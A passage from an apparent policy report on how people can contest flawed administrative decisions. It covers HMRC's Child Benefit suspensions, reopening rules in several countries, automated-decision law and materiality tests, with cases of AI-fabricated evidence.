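*H* is only the harm caused by waiting, since the office would pay her the £970 later. Suppose waiting would cost her £100 in late fees and interest, and the office would fail to recover £400 of the £970 if it paid her wrongly. It should then pay now if it is more than 80% sure that she is entitled. If waiting also brings a one in twenty chance of losing her flat, which would cost her £10,000, *H* rises to £600 and the threshold falls to 40%. The employer's corrected return almost certainly puts her above both thresholds.

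Keeping a decision in force while it is checked can be right when lifting it could harm someone else. Suppose a council has suspended a childminder over an allegation of violence, and some of the evidence becomes doubtful. If the council lifts the suspension immediately and the allegation is true, a child may get hurt. The council would do better to keep the suspension, check the evidence within days, and pay the childminder for lost work if the allegation proves false.

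### Child Benefit: suspending first and checking later

HMRC had to decide whether to keep paying Child Benefit to families while it checked if they had moved abroad. The benefit goes to 6.9 million families and cost £13.3 billion in 2024–25. Parents must normally live in the UK, but HMRC may hear nothing from them between their first claim for a baby and the child's sixteenth birthday. If a family emigrates without telling HMRC, the payments can continue for years.

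The National Audit Office describes a 2024 pilot that used the Home Office's airline passenger data to find such families. HMRC sent the Home Office the details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants, and the Home Office identified 4,262 who appeared to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. Experienced HMRC staff then looked for these people in PAYE, the payroll tax system, because someone who still earns a wage in Britain has probably not emigrated. This check removed 12% of the matches, and other checks removed 2%. HMRC suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 claimants and asked them for evidence that they lived in the UK. It found 61% of them ineligible. The other 1,411 families were entitled to their payments but had temporarily lost them.

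When HMRC expanded the exercise in August 2025, it moved the payroll check from the start of the process to the end, because the experienced staff weren't available and HMRC thought the check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. It also sent a 14-page form with 73 questions to parents who had flown to countries in the European Economic Area. The data now covered five years of travel instead of one, which HMRC had not planned and noticed only later. Staff agreed the first two changes at a workshop, and no single senior official was responsible for the exercise. The cross-government board was reviewing the data sharing, but HMRC didn't tell it about the changes.

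By the end of October HMRC had opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended payment at the start of each one. It told the National Audit Office that it used no automated decision-making, because staff suspended each payment by hand. But without the payroll check, those staff had little evidence except the travel data.

The data was often misleading, partly because it included planned trips. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* describes one mother whose child had an epileptic seizure at the departure gate, and another who was in intensive care with sepsis when she was due to fly to Portugal. Both lost their Child Benefit over trips they never made. The data also covered only flights, so a parent who flew out and came home by ferry still appeared to be abroad.

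The problem was worst in Northern Ireland, where people often return through the Republic of Ireland and cross the land border, so the Home Office has no record of their return. HMRC's chief executive told Parliament's Treasury Committee in September that 744 of the 826 Northern Ireland claimants in the exercise (90%) were eligible (Marks, 2026).

HMRC realised in mid-October that it had to act, as more and more claimants called. Calls had already jumped from 403 to 1,131 in the week of 29 September, but HMRC expected more calls as it opened more cases, and complaints about Child Benefit hadn't risen. In the week of 20 October it opened 5,240 new enquiries, more than in any other week and over a fifth of the total. Stopping new suspensions would only have delayed finding some ineligible claims. HMRC stopped them at the end of the month.

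HMRC then brought back a simpler payroll check and applied it to the families whose payments it had suspended. By mid-November the check had automatically restored 5,327 payments, with arrears. HMRC also apologised, let parents confirm their eligibility by telephone, and gave them four more weeks to send evidence.

The missing payroll check caused only part of the harm. By April 2026 HMRC had cleared 14,156 families, and the check accounted for 5,327 of them. The check can't clear parents who are self-employed or have no job. Most of the other 8,829 families would probably have lost their payments even if HMRC had run the check first, as the 1,411 did in the pilot. To protect them, HMRC would have had to ask for evidence before stopping their payments.

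### Why the early results misled

Marks's letter includes a table of the results at the end of each month, with rounded figures. These are some of its rows:

| Month | Eligible | Ineligible | Still open | Ineligible, as a share of closed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2,500 | 600 | 20,800 | 19% |
| November 2025 | 10,800 | 1,000 | 12,000 | 8% |
| December 2025 | 12,800 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 8% |
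| January 2026 | 13,100 | 5,000 | 5,700 | 27% |
| February 2026 | 13,700 | 9,600 | 500 | 41% |
| July 2026 (to the 27th) | 14,400 | 9,300 | 100 | 39% |

The November figures suggested that more than nine out of ten suspensions were wrong, but this was too high because HMRC settled eligible parents' cases sooner. Those parents had good reason to reply quickly, and the payroll check cleared thousands more at once. People who had moved abroad often didn't reply, so HMRC had to wait for their deadlines to pass. By the end of December, it had finished 93% of its enquiries into people it eventually found eligible, but only 10% of its enquiries into people it eventually found ineligible.

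On the November figures, the final share of ineligible families could have been anywhere from 4% to 55%, because HMRC had found 1,000 of the 23,800 families ineligible and had not decided 12,000 cases. If ministers had relied on the 8% and restored every payment permanently, they would have kept paying more than 9,000 ineligible families.

HMRC's public statements added to the confusion. According to the Treasury Committee, HMRC said in November 2025 that around 15% of the families were eligible. This was roughly the share of all the families that it had cleared so far, and most cases were still open. The figure rose to 71% in January and fell to about 60% in March, according to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*. HMRC had made recording errors, including counting cases it had screened but never opened, according to Beyond The Vote's *Correspondence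 from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026). An internal HMRC report in mid-November still predicted that about 64% of the families would prove ineligible.

A random sample would have given a better early estimate. HMRC opened about 2,000 enquiries before it scaled up in mid-September. It could have picked 400 of them at random and resolved each one, including those where nobody replied, to estimate the ineligible share to within about five percentage points. HMRC would have had to delay the expansion by a couple of months, but it would have learned about the Dublin route and the cancelled trips from a few hundred families instead of many thousands.

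Even the 39% is uncertain. HMRC ends payments to people who don't respond, so some of the 9,300 may simply have missed a letter. In the pilot, about 14% of findings of ineligibility were later reversed on appeal, according to The Detail. But some ineligible parents may have kept their benefit by giving false answers by phone.

### From proof to lead

Travel data that fails to prove emigration can still be a good reason to question a claimant. In the pilot, it narrowed 200,000 claimants to 4,262, more than half of whom proved ineligible. The data is a stronger lead for some groups than for others. HMRC now leaves out Northern Ireland claimants who travel to the Republic, but includes those who fly elsewhere because they are ineligible about as often as claimants in the rest of the UK.

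A lead is enough reason to send a letter, but HMRC also suspended payments. The internal report defended this as a way to protect public money and said that it had the effect of "prompting customers to contact us", as The Detail reports. Giving families a month's notice first would have cost little compared with the £60 million that HMRC estimates the exercise saved. The average family receives about £170 a month at 2026–27 rates, so another month's payments to all 9,300 ineligible families would have come to about £1.6 million, which HMRC could have tried to recover. Each month of suspension would have withheld about £2.5 million from the 14,400 eligible families.

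HMRC restarted the exercise in March 2026 with a different process:

1. The Home Office compares claims with ferry and Channel Tunnel records as well as flights.
2. HMRC checks payroll records and removes people who still work in the UK. It also removes cases where the child was born after the absence.
3. It writes to the remaining claimants and gives them a month to reply, while it goes on paying them. It asks for two kinds of evidence instead of four, and since April people have been able to send it online.
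4. If they don't reply, HMRC suspends payment and gives them another month.
5. Only then does it decide whether to end the benefit. Claimants can ask for a review and then appeal.

HMRC began with 50 new cases a week and had a separate team check how staff handled each one. By 27 July it had opened almost 4,100 enquiries and closed about 650, and almost half of the closed cases were ineligible. Marks says this shows that the exercise still finds many ineligible claims. That may well be right, but about 84% of the cases were still open, so the "almost half" figure could prove as misleading as the November figure.

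The £60 million was less than half of the £128 million HMRC had first expected to save in 2025–26. Marks also expects the total saving to fall short of the £350 million forecast in the Autumn Budget of 2024. By April 2026 HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, about one in 280 of the eligible families, at an average of £63 each. HMRC cited the low figure when auditors asked about claimants' experience, but it paid only people who could show financial loss or distress, and many parents may not have known they could ask. HMRC couldn't tell the auditors the average time families had waited for their payments to resume. With the dates of each suspension and reinstatement, it could have sent every eligible family a small standard sum without waiting for a claim.

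### Effects that nobody can undo

HMRC could pay the missing money later, but a late payment doesn't always repair the harm done in the meantime. Andrew Snowden, a Conservative MP, warned that even a short suspension can cause a poor household to miss rent, take on new debts or depend on food banks (The Detail, *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands*). A family that has lost its home can't move back in when the arrears arrive if the landlord has found another tenant.

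Other decisions concern an event that happens only once. The authorities in Birmingham banned supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from their team's match at Aston Villa on 6 November 2025. West Midlands Police had argued for the ban in a report to the city's Safety Advisory Group. The report cited a match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place, according to Radio Royal's *Police chief apologises for erroneous Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban evidence*. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, at first told MPs that the mistake came from a Google search and that the force hadn't used AI. Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error behind decision* reports that he later admitted the fictitious match had come from Microsoft's Copilot.

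By then the Villa match was weeks in the past. The ban had also rested on other flawed evidence, according to eNCA's *UK police chief blames AI for error in evidence*. Before the report went out, someone could have checked the West Ham fixture in a few minutes. Afterwards the police could only apologise and correct their records. The correction is still worth making, because another city's police might otherwise cite the Birmingham ban as evidence that Maccabi's supporters are dangerous.

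An organisation can prepare for such cases by adding to the decision record the date after which nobody can undo the effect. For the football ban it was 6 November. For Pell it might be the day her landlord can evict her, and for a rejected job applicant the day the employer hires someone else. Staff can then check the cases with the nearest dates first rather than in order of arrival. If they can't finish in time, they should try to postpone the effect, for instance by guaranteeing Pell's rent for a month. If the date passes first, the office can pay her moving costs and help her find another flat, but it can't give her back the old one.

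## Who can have a decision reopened, and until when

Joan Pell's benefits office can stop collecting her £1,940 debt while it checks her case, but it needs a legal power to cancel the debt, and most such powers have deadlines. When her employer corrects the pay figure in February, the decision is seven months old.

Pell could try to get the decision changed in three ways. She could appeal to the tribunal, which must hear anyone who applies in time, but her month to apply ended on 14 August. The office could reopen the decision, either at her request or because its own staff noticed the error. Or a court or regulator could order the office to act. She would normally have had to ask a British court for a review within three months. Regulators can step in later, but their action may not change individual decisions. For example, *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825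 million fine on Uber to decisions that software made about people without meaningful human involvement. A fine of that size gives other companies a reason to be careful, but it doesn't by itself reverse any decisions.

Someone who learns of a false input late therefore depends mainly on the body's own power to reopen.

### Reopening powers in three countries

| Rule | Ground | Time limit | How far back payment reaches |
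|---|---|---|---|
| US Social Security | Any reason | 12 months | No separate cap |
| US Social Security | Good cause, such as new and material evidence | Four years | No separate cap |
| US Social Security | Special grounds, including fraud | None | No separate cap |
| UK benefits | Any ground | One month, or up to 13 in special circumstances | Start of the original decision |
| UK benefits | Official error | None | Start of the original decision |
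| German social benefits (section 44) | Wrong facts or wrong law | None | Four years |
| Other German decisions (section 51) | New evidence, or a change in the facts or law | Three months from learning of it | No fixed cap |

The American rules come from the Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays federal pensions and disability benefits. Under SSA's *§ 404.988. Conditions for reopening*, a corrected pay record would probably be good cause, so the person would have four years to get the decision reopened. For Supplemental Security Income, a means-tested benefit more like a Pell Grant, SSA's *§ 416.1488. Conditions for reopening* allows only two years. After that, a decision can be reopened only for fraud or "similar fault".

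The special grounds for pensions are a little wider. One ground is an error "on the face of the evidence" that the agency considered. But £2,940 a month looks like an ordinary salary, so Pell's pay record would not show the mistake on its face. Another ground covers certain corrections to a worker's earnings record, but only if SSA or the Railroad Retirement Board already held evidence of the earnings at the time of the decision.

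SSA can decline to reopen a decision even within the time limits, though it usually reopens one when the conditions are met, according to its *Reopening and Revising Determinations and Decisions*. SSA's *Reopening Final Determinations or Decisions Under the Rules of Administrative Finality* states that a person can't appeal a refusal.

British law gives Pell more time than her letter suggested. Williams explains in *Catalogue of errors* that a claimant can ask the office to revise a decision on any ground within one month, which the office can extend by up to 12 months. Pell would have to show that special circumstances kept her from applying sooner, and the longer she waited, the stronger they would have to be. The fact that her letter left out the pay figure would help her show this.

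If the payroll swap had come to light two years later, she would have had to prove *official error*, which allows revision at any time. The Upper Tribunal's *TR & Anor v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (ESA)* (2025) quotes the definition used for several benefits, which excludes any error that someone outside the department "caused or materially contributed to". The payroll clerk is an outsider, so the swap does not qualify. But if the swap had led the office to pay the manager too much benefit, the office could have revised that decision at any time, because factual mistakes that favour the claimant have no deadline. So after 13 months, the office can more easily use a corrected figure to recover an overpayment than to make up an underpayment.

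Pell can argue that the caseworker made an official error by never opening her claim form, which gave her pay as £870 and contradicted the tax authority's figure. Williams notes that a decision-maker who doesn't look at all the evidence may have made such an error. He also argues, with some caution, that an outsider can contribute to a wrong decision without contributing to the official's mistake. The clerk supplied the false figure but had nothing to do with the caseworker's failure to check it. Pell would need the access log to prove that the caseworker never opened the form. Williams says that offices often don't record detailed reasons, so claimants have to infer that someone made an error.

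A claimant who can raise an official error may get more than that one error corrected. In one Upper Tribunal case, a man known as GD asked in March 2022 for revision of a decision from April 2018. The department refused, and a lower tribunal held that he was years too late to appeal. Three Upper Tribunal judges disagreed. They held that GD could appeal because the department had considered a request whose grounds, if true, could amount to an official error. He did not have to prove the error first. The lower tribunal then had to consider the full merits of the original decision, so it could correct a plain factual mistake that would not by itself have justified a late revision. According to Williams, housing benefit is an exception because claimants cannot appeal a refusal to revise for official error. Pell would therefore have to go to court.

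British law is less generous when officials used an input to prove something it can't lawfully prove. Suppose a court rules for the first time that travel records can't lawfully establish where a family lives. Officials who relied on them earlier made an error of law, but it doesn't count as an "official error" if only the later ruling revealed it. For most purposes, the new interpretation applies only from the date of the ruling.

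Under Section 44 of Book X of the German Social Code, an authority must withdraw a decision that wrongly denied someone benefits because it rested on incorrect facts, no matter who made the mistake and even after the appeal deadline. People who deliberately gave false information lose this right. *§ 44 SGB X Rücknahme eines rechtswidrigen nicht begünstigenden Verwaltungsakts* (2018), staff guidance from the Bundesagentur für Arbeit, the federal employment agency, sets the start of back payments at four years before 1 January of the year in which the person applies. An application on 30 December 2018 therefore reaches back to 1 January 2014, but one made three days later would reach only to 1 January 2015. At Pell's £485 a month, the difference would be £5,820.

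The authority doesn't have to reopen a decision if all the money at stake falls outside the four years, according to case law reported by DGUV, the German accident insurers' association. But the four-year cap doesn't apply to demands for repayment, so someone in Pell's position in Germany could challenge her debt even after ten years. Basic income support has tighter rules. The Bundesagentur für Arbeit has a one-year limit and a four-year limit, and applies the four-year limit when someone seeks a review to avoid repaying money.

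Other German decisions, such as the loss of a trading licence, come under section 51 of the Administrative Procedure Act. Bavaria has a parallel provision, Gesetze Bayern's *Art. 51 Wiederaufgreifen des Verfahrens*. It requires the authority to reconsider if new evidence would have led to a better result for the person, unless they were grossly at fault for not raising the matter earlier. The person must apply within three months of learning of the ground, so they can still apply if an error surfaces years later. The deadline is easy to miss, for instance if finding a lawyer takes four months. After that, the authority may still withdraw an unlawful decision under Gesetze Bayern's *Art. 48 Rücknahme eines rechtswidrigen Verwaltungsakts*.

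Text that a language model invented doesn't clearly fall under the older grounds for reopening a decision. Austria's general law, in JUSLINE's *§ 69 AVG Wiederaufnahme des Verfahrens*, lists forged documents and false testimony. A phone call that a model made up is probably neither, because nobody lied. The person would have to rely on the separate ground of new facts or evidence, and show that they weren't at fault for not raising them earlier.

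### An unexplained tax bill in eleven legal systems

In *Case 5*, Zußner and Wang (2026) join lawyers from nine other legal systems to analyse an invented case. A data-mining program flags a taxpayer, Mrs Lupin, for possible fraud, and the tax authority sends her a bill and a penalty. She says she earned the same amount and paid the same tax the year before. The authority can't explain why it sent the bill.

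The taxpayer would win in most of the eleven legal systems, without having to show what went wrong inside the program. A British or Dutch court would probably cancel the bill because the authority gave no reasons. A German court would not accept the flag as a justification and would work out the correct tax itself. In France, secrecy rules for fraud prevention would keep her from seeing the program's code, but the authority would have to prove that it was entitled to impose the penalty. The American contributors think a court is unlikely to decide the matter afresh, and expect her to rely on the tax agency's internal appeal, where a human would have to explain the decision or drop it.

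Pell could have used the same argument. Her letter didn't include the income figure, so she could have complained in July that the office had given no proper reasons, without knowing that a clerk had swapped two numbers. But the argument works only before the deadline. The German contributors say that Mrs Lupin is probably too late to challenge her earlier tax bills in court, and that the authority can no longer withdraw them. On their account, German law would reopen an old benefit decision based on a false income figure, but not an old tax bill based on the same figure.

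### What the laws on automated decisions add

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions with legal or similarly serious effects that an organisation makes solely by automated means. If the organisation relies on the exceptions for contracts or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) notes that official guidance suggests an internal review but doesn't specify how to carry it out. Public bodies mostly rely on a third exception, for decisions authorised by law, and that law has to supply the safeguards. A benefits claimant may therefore have different rights from a bank's customer. Article 22 sets no deadline for contesting a decision and doesn't require an organisation to remake an old one.

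The word "solely" may exclude fewer cases than it seems. If human involvement has to be meaningful, as Rijo's definition suggests, Pell can point to the record showing that the caseworker approved her debt without opening her claim form. Britain wrote this test into law in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced the British version of Article 22. The Act permits more automated decisions but lets people contest those in which no human was meaningfully involved.

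The EU may change its own version. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR as part of the package described in *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026). *Digital rulebook* (Council of the EU, 2026) announced on 21 October that the member states had agreed their position. The European Parliament must also approve the amendments before they become law.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some decisions that Article 22 misses. It entitles people to a clear explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, even if a human made the final choice. It applies only to the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which include those that public authorities use to grant or reclaim benefits. A claimant like Pell in an EU country could therefore use it, but Mrs Lupin probably couldn't. In the EU part of *Case 5*, Leonardo Parona argues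 that the Act's exception for detecting financial fraud excludes her tax program from the list. Article 86 may also have little practical effect until December 2027, because the high-risk rules have been postponed until then.

An explanation can provide grounds for reopening a decision, but it doesn't reopen it. If Pell learned two years later that the decision had relied on pay of £2,940 a month, she would see at once that the figure was wrong, but she would still need something like section 44 to get the decision changed.

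Australia's privacy law will require organisations to describe certain automated decisions in their privacy policies from 10 December 2026. People may learn from these policies that software helped decide their case, but not which figure it used. California's rules on automated decisions, which businesses must follow from January 2027, are more useful because they let people ask for information about a particular decision. But they don't cover public bodies, and they give no general right to have an old decision remade.

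### Two accounts of contestability

Researchers disagree about what makes a decision contestable. Huang and Grote define contestability narrowly, as giving people information they can use to demand that a decision be revoked, which for them includes having it reviewed, corrected or rerun. They contrast this with a broader account by Alfrink and colleagues, in which contestability protects people against fallible and unjust systems by making human intervention possible, within a procedural relationship between those people and the humans in control.

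Lyons and colleagues also take a broad view, wanting people to have an explanation of a decision, ways to challenge it and a process for reviewing it. They analysed 65 submissions to an Australian consultation on AI ethics. The contributors disagreed about what contestability meant, but they saw it as a protection for individuals and wanted people to be able to contest AI decisions through the same processes as human ones.

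Huang and Grote prefer the narrow account because one person challenging one decision needs different information from someone judging whether to use a model at all. They examine a common kind of explanation, which describes a change that would have altered the result. "You would have kept your benefit if you had earned less than £1,600 a month" would have exposed the error in Pell's case immediately, because the decision depended on a single figure and she earned £870. A mortgage decision may depend on dozens of figures. The bank might tell Aisha, correctly, that a larger deposit would have helped, but this would not reveal the mistake about her debts. Huang and Grote suggest letting people test a limited number of changes they choose, with help from a caseworker. Without a limit, someone might reconstruct the model or extract sensitive information from it.

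The broad account is better suited to faults in a rule. A family that lost Child Benefit because of an accurate travel record would have no error to point to. They would need to explain their return through Dublin to an official with the authority to act on it. But a conversation is of limited use to someone who doesn't know what to ask, which was Pell's position in July. An office that can afford only one improvement should print the pay figure in the letter, because it costs almost nothing and would let many people spot the mistake themselves.

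On both accounts, the person affected usually has to start the process. Huang and Grote point out that the organisation may prefer the error to stay hidden, since finding it could lead to legal claims.

### Who appeals, and who doesn't

Lyons and colleagues cite a survey of 519 social media users about content moderation, in which 230 (44%) had appealed. Many of those 230 had trouble because platforms gave no instructions or never answered. The 44% may be too high for users in general, since people who respond to such a survey probably care more about moderation than most. It is also a poor guide to appeal rates for benefits decisions, because a false pay figure in a government database is harder for the person affected to notice than a missing post.

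The people who don't appeal are often those with the most to lose. Lyons and colleagues list cost, time and ignorance of legal rights as barriers to going to court, and note that automated decisions can affect vulnerable communities disproportionately. The other claimant before the Upper Tribunal, known as TR, has a permanent cognitive impairment after a brain haemorrhage. In 2017 the department refused her a disability benefit, then refused again when she asked it to reconsider. She didn't appeal to the tribunal. She raised the matter again only after the department invited her to, and her uncle wrote the reply.

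The success rate of appeals depends heavily on the kind of fault. Users won 98% of their appeals over the Colombian police cartoon because every removal resulted from the same mistake. In HMRC's Child Benefit pilot, appeals reversed about 14% of ineligibility findings. As with the removed posts, even a high success rate can leave most of the wrong decisions in place if few people appeal. If a faulty payroll file creates debts for 1,000 people, and nearly all of the 100 who appeal win, most of the other 900 are probably repaying money they don't owe.

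### Should the office have to search?

The office is much better placed than those 900 people to find the error. In February, Pell's true pay and her debt were in the same database.

German guidance requires the employment agency to correct an unlawful decision if it recognises the error in a particular case, for instance while working on the file or after an audit. The agency doesn't have to check its decisions at regular intervals. This division is sensible, but it lets an office avoid recognising errors by not looking for them. If no human reads the corrected pay figure, staff can truthfully say they didn't know about the mistake. The duty to search should therefore start when a source sends a correction, whether or not anyone has opened it.

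Administrators can reasonably object that finding and reopening old decisions takes a lot of work. The department invited TR to come forward while looking for people affected by two rulings on disability benefit. Her uncle replied in January 2022, and the department took six months to decide that the rulings made no difference to her. After several more stages, the Upper Tribunal sent her case back to a new tribunal in 2025, eight years after the original refusal. Staff who work on old cases like hers aren't deciding new claims, and some new claimants have no other income. But a search for decisions that used payroll reference 5521 would find very few. The work becomes substantial only when an error affects thousands of people, and then the case for finding them is much stronger.

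Another worry is that people will keep asking for the same decision to be reopened. German courts allow an authority to rely on the decision's finality and refuse without a detailed explanation if the request gives no hint of an error. If the person offers new facts or evidence, the authority has to check them, but it can still refuse if they are not new or do not matter.

A search could also hurt some claimants, since it would find the manager as well as Pell. Under the British rules, the office could then revise the manager's benefit at any time. Bavaria's law protects recipients more, by restricting the withdrawal of payments they relied on. Any duty to search should come with a similar restriction, or people will have good reason not to report errors in their records.

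An office shouldn't be the only judge of its own mistakes. Allars (2024), in *Automated Decision-Making and Review of Administrative Decisions*, warns that Australia's existing powers to correct errors, internal reviews and appeals may not deal satisfactorily with automated decisions. In the Robodebt scheme, the software carried out an unlawful policy that officials deliberately kept in place, so searching for wrong data would have missed the main fault. Australia's royal commission on the scheme recommended independent monitoring of automated decisions. A monitor would be more useful if it could order a search as well as recommend one. People also need a right to appeal when an office refuses to reopen a decision. Without that right, an American who finds a false input after three years has to rely on the goodwill of the agency that used it.

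## Testing whether the outcome stands without the input

An office with the power to reopen a decision must still work out whether the false input affected the outcome. Joan Pell's case is simple. Her real pay was £870 a month, well under the £1,600 limit, so without the false figure there is no debt. It is much harder when the decider had several reasons and only one was false. The office then needs a *materiality test* to determine whether the outcome could have been different without the false input. A provenance expression can show whether a decision has any recorded support left, but how much doubt about the outcome is enough to undo the decision depends on each country's law.

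Owen Marsh, a hypothetical tenant, reported a pay rise late and received £2,400 too much housing benefit. He asks the council to write off the debt, which it may do if recovery would be unfair. A caseworker refuses, citing Marsh's admission by phone that he knew about the overpayment, his £3,000 in savings, and one earlier late report of a change. The caseworker adds that "taking everything together" recovery is fair. The savings and the earlier late report are real, but the language model that summarised Marsh's file made up the phone call.

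| Form of the test | When the refusal falls | Result for Marsh |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | The caseworker relied on a false input | Falls |
| Could have differed (Australia) | A different outcome was a realistic possibility | Falls |
| Inevitably the same (England before 2015) | The same outcome was not inevitable | Falls |
| Highly likely the same (England now) | The court isn't satisfied that much the same outcome was highly likely | Falls, unless the council has good evidence of how it treats savings |
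| Harmless error (US federal agencies) | The error did harm, and the agency's other stated reasons can't carry the decision | Probably falls, because the caseworker combined the reasons |
| Probably would have differed | Marsh shows a better than even chance of a write-off | Probably stands |
| Other sufficient evidence (Canadian refugee law, by analogy) | The remaining evidence can't justify the outcome | Probably stands |

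If regulations banned write-offs for anyone with more than £2,500 in savings, the refusal would stand under every form of the test except the automatic one. Courts reserve the automatic form mostly for faults such as a biased decision-maker, where the effect on the outcome does not matter.

The "probably" form is the usual standard for compensation, where claimants have to prove that a mistake caused their loss, but it is a poor standard for deciding which cases to reopen. Suppose the model put false admissions into 1,000 files like Marsh's, and 100 of those people would otherwise have had their debts written off, but nothing shows which 100. Each refusal then has a 90% chance of being right. Under the "probably" form no refusal is overturned, and a court might well call 90% "highly likely" too, so all 100 people go on paying. Under the Australian form the council has to make 1,000 new decisions.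 If each takes an hour, that is ten hours of work for each debt written off, which seems reasonable for £2,400.

### Australia: could, not would

The leading Australian case, the High Court's *LPDT v Minister for Immigration, Citizenship, Migrant Services and Multicultural Affairs* (2024), also involved an event for which there was no evidence. LPDT, a Vietnamese man who had lived in Australia since 1997, lost his visa in 2019 after several prison sentences. A tribunal had to weigh a list of factors in deciding whether to give it back. The tribunal held against him that he had reoffended after a formal warning about his visa. There was not a "skerrick" of evidence that anyone had warned him, as McDonald-Norman's *What If?* quotes from an earlier appeal. The tribunal also misapplied two paragraphs on how serious his crimes were.

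The judges in that earlier appeal accepted that the tribunal had made these errors, but thought the errors had made no difference because the rest of the case against him was so strong. The High Court unanimously disagreed. A court has to consider whether the decision "could, not would" realistically have been different, and it can dismiss only fanciful or improbable possibilities. The errors were part of how the tribunal weighed the factors, and working out how it would have weighed them without the errors was "improper speculation".

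Justice Beech-Jones, who wrote separately, said the threshold has to be this low in such a case because a court could find the errors harmless only by judging for itself how serious LPDT's crimes were, which was the tribunal's job. He also thought a court should consider the errors together, even if they were separate. An office should do the same. If all three of the caseworker's reasons for refusing Marsh proved false, and the council tested each one while leaving the other two in place, it could conclude each time that the refusal still stood.

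The applicant must show that an error was material, but that isn't difficult. In another High Court case, the tribunal had denied Mr Nathanson a fair chance to address incidents of domestic violence. According to CommBar Matters' *An “Undemanding” Standard*, he only had to point to the possibility that he could have said more about how the tribunal should view those incidents. He didn't have to produce the evidence he would have used.

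### England: highly likely the same

In judicial review, where a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully, English courts used to withhold a remedy only if the outcome would inevitably have been the same. The *Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015* made unlawful decisions harder to overturn by requiring the High Court to refuse a remedy if it appears "highly likely" that the outcome for the applicant "would not have been substantially different" without the unlawful conduct. The court can disregard this rule only for reasons of exceptional public interest. Green and Rowlands (2026), in *Making a difference?*, point out that the outcome no longer has to be exactly the same, and that refusing a remedy is now a duty rather than a choice.

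The rule works best when someone has since done the work missing from the original decision. A Welsh national park authority resolved to approve two farm developments before its planning committee had seen the required environmental assessments. The finished assessments concluded that certain conditions would protect the River Wye, and the committee had already imposed materially identical ones. The first judge refused a remedy, and the Court of Appeal upheld the refusal (*Bradbury CA Judgment*). Marsh's council could similarly check its phone recordings. If it found a real call in which he made the same admission, the false summary would hardly matter.

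Without that kind of evidence, the body that made the mistake is in a weak position. Ms Hippolyte, from St Lucia, applied for permanent residence under the Windrush Scheme. The Home Secretary refused because Ms Hippolyte had travelled abroad too often, and did not consider making an exception. The first judge thought an exception highly unlikely and refused relief. The Court of Appeal reversed that ruling in 2025, because the Home Secretary had given no evidence of what she would have done and the judge had in effect made the Home Secretary's decision. According to Jackson's *The “highly likely” test under s.31(2A) of the Senior Courts Act*, no appeal court had previously overturned a refusal of relief under this rule.

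UK Human Rights Blog's *Substantially Different?* (2026) advises public bodies to support such arguments with a witness statement. But an official who writes a statement after someone has sued has an incentive to remember that the result would have been the same. A decision record is better evidence, because the official makes it before anyone knows which input is false. If Marsh's caseworker had recorded that the savings alone were enough, the council would have a decent argument that the phone call didn't matter.

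A July 2026 ruling indicates how high the "highly likely" threshold is. Bromley council in London decided to close an adult education centre without consulting the 99 people with learning difficulties and disabilities who used it. The first judge held that consulting them would have made no difference. The Court of Appeal cancelled the closure, because the council might have kept some classes on the site alongside new housing. According to Solicitors Journal's *R (BUJ) v London Borough of Bromley*, Lord Justice Dingemans thought it possible, "perhaps probable", that the council would decide the same way again, but not highly likely. So a public body needs to show a good deal more than a 51% chance that its decision would have been the same.

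### The United States: harmless errors and stated reasons

When American courts review a federal agency's decision, the Administrative Procedure Act requires them to take account of "the rule of prejudicial error", which means that a harmless mistake doesn't undo the decision. In *Shinseki v. Sanders* (2009), a case about veterans' benefits, the Supreme Court held that the person challenging the decision normally has to show that the error did harm.

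The other rule, from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), is that a court can uphold an agency's decision only on the grounds the agency itself gave. If Marsh's council were a federal agency, its lawyers couldn't defend the refusal by pointing out that he owns an expensive car, because the caseworker never mentioned it.

The two rules can conflict, as they did in *Calcutt v. FDIC* (2023). A bank regulator had barred Harry Calcutt, a Michigan banker, from the industry. An appeals court found that the regulator had misapplied the law but upheld the ban because it thought the evidence was strong enough. The Supreme Court held that the regulator, not the court, had to reconsider the case. A court can decline to send a case back only if there is no real doubt about what the agency would do.

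The *Chenery* rule has become more useful now that an office can ask a language model for a new justification. Within seconds, a model could write Marsh a refusal letter that relied on his savings and left out the phone call. The letter might be convincing, but it would not be evidence of why the caseworker refused him.

### Horvath and the quotation that no court wrote

In November 2026, a judge of Canada's Federal Court set aside a decision because it quoted a Federal Court ruling that did not appear to exist. The case concerned Dezso Horvath, who had once worked for the Hungarian police and got refugee status in Canada in 2016. According to *Jurisprudence fantôme à la SPR* (Fleury, 2026), Canada's border agency learned six years later of a Hungarian warrant for his arrest for harassment. The Canadian government had information that Hungary had convicted him of harassing a former partner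 between 2015 and 2017. Horvath said he had known nothing of the charge or the conviction, and that the police force had invented the case to retaliate against him.

The minister asked the Refugee Protection Division, a branch of Canada's Immigration and Refugee Board, to take away Horvath's refugee status. The Refugee Convention excludes anyone who committed "a serious non-political crime" before the host country admitted them as a refugee, so the case depended largely on whether harassment was serious enough. In December 2024 a board member held that it was, that Horvath had concealed the offence, and that he would not have qualified if he had declared it. In support, the member quoted a sentence from a Federal Court ruling, without naming the case, which said that Canadian courts had always treated criminal harassment as a crime of this kind.

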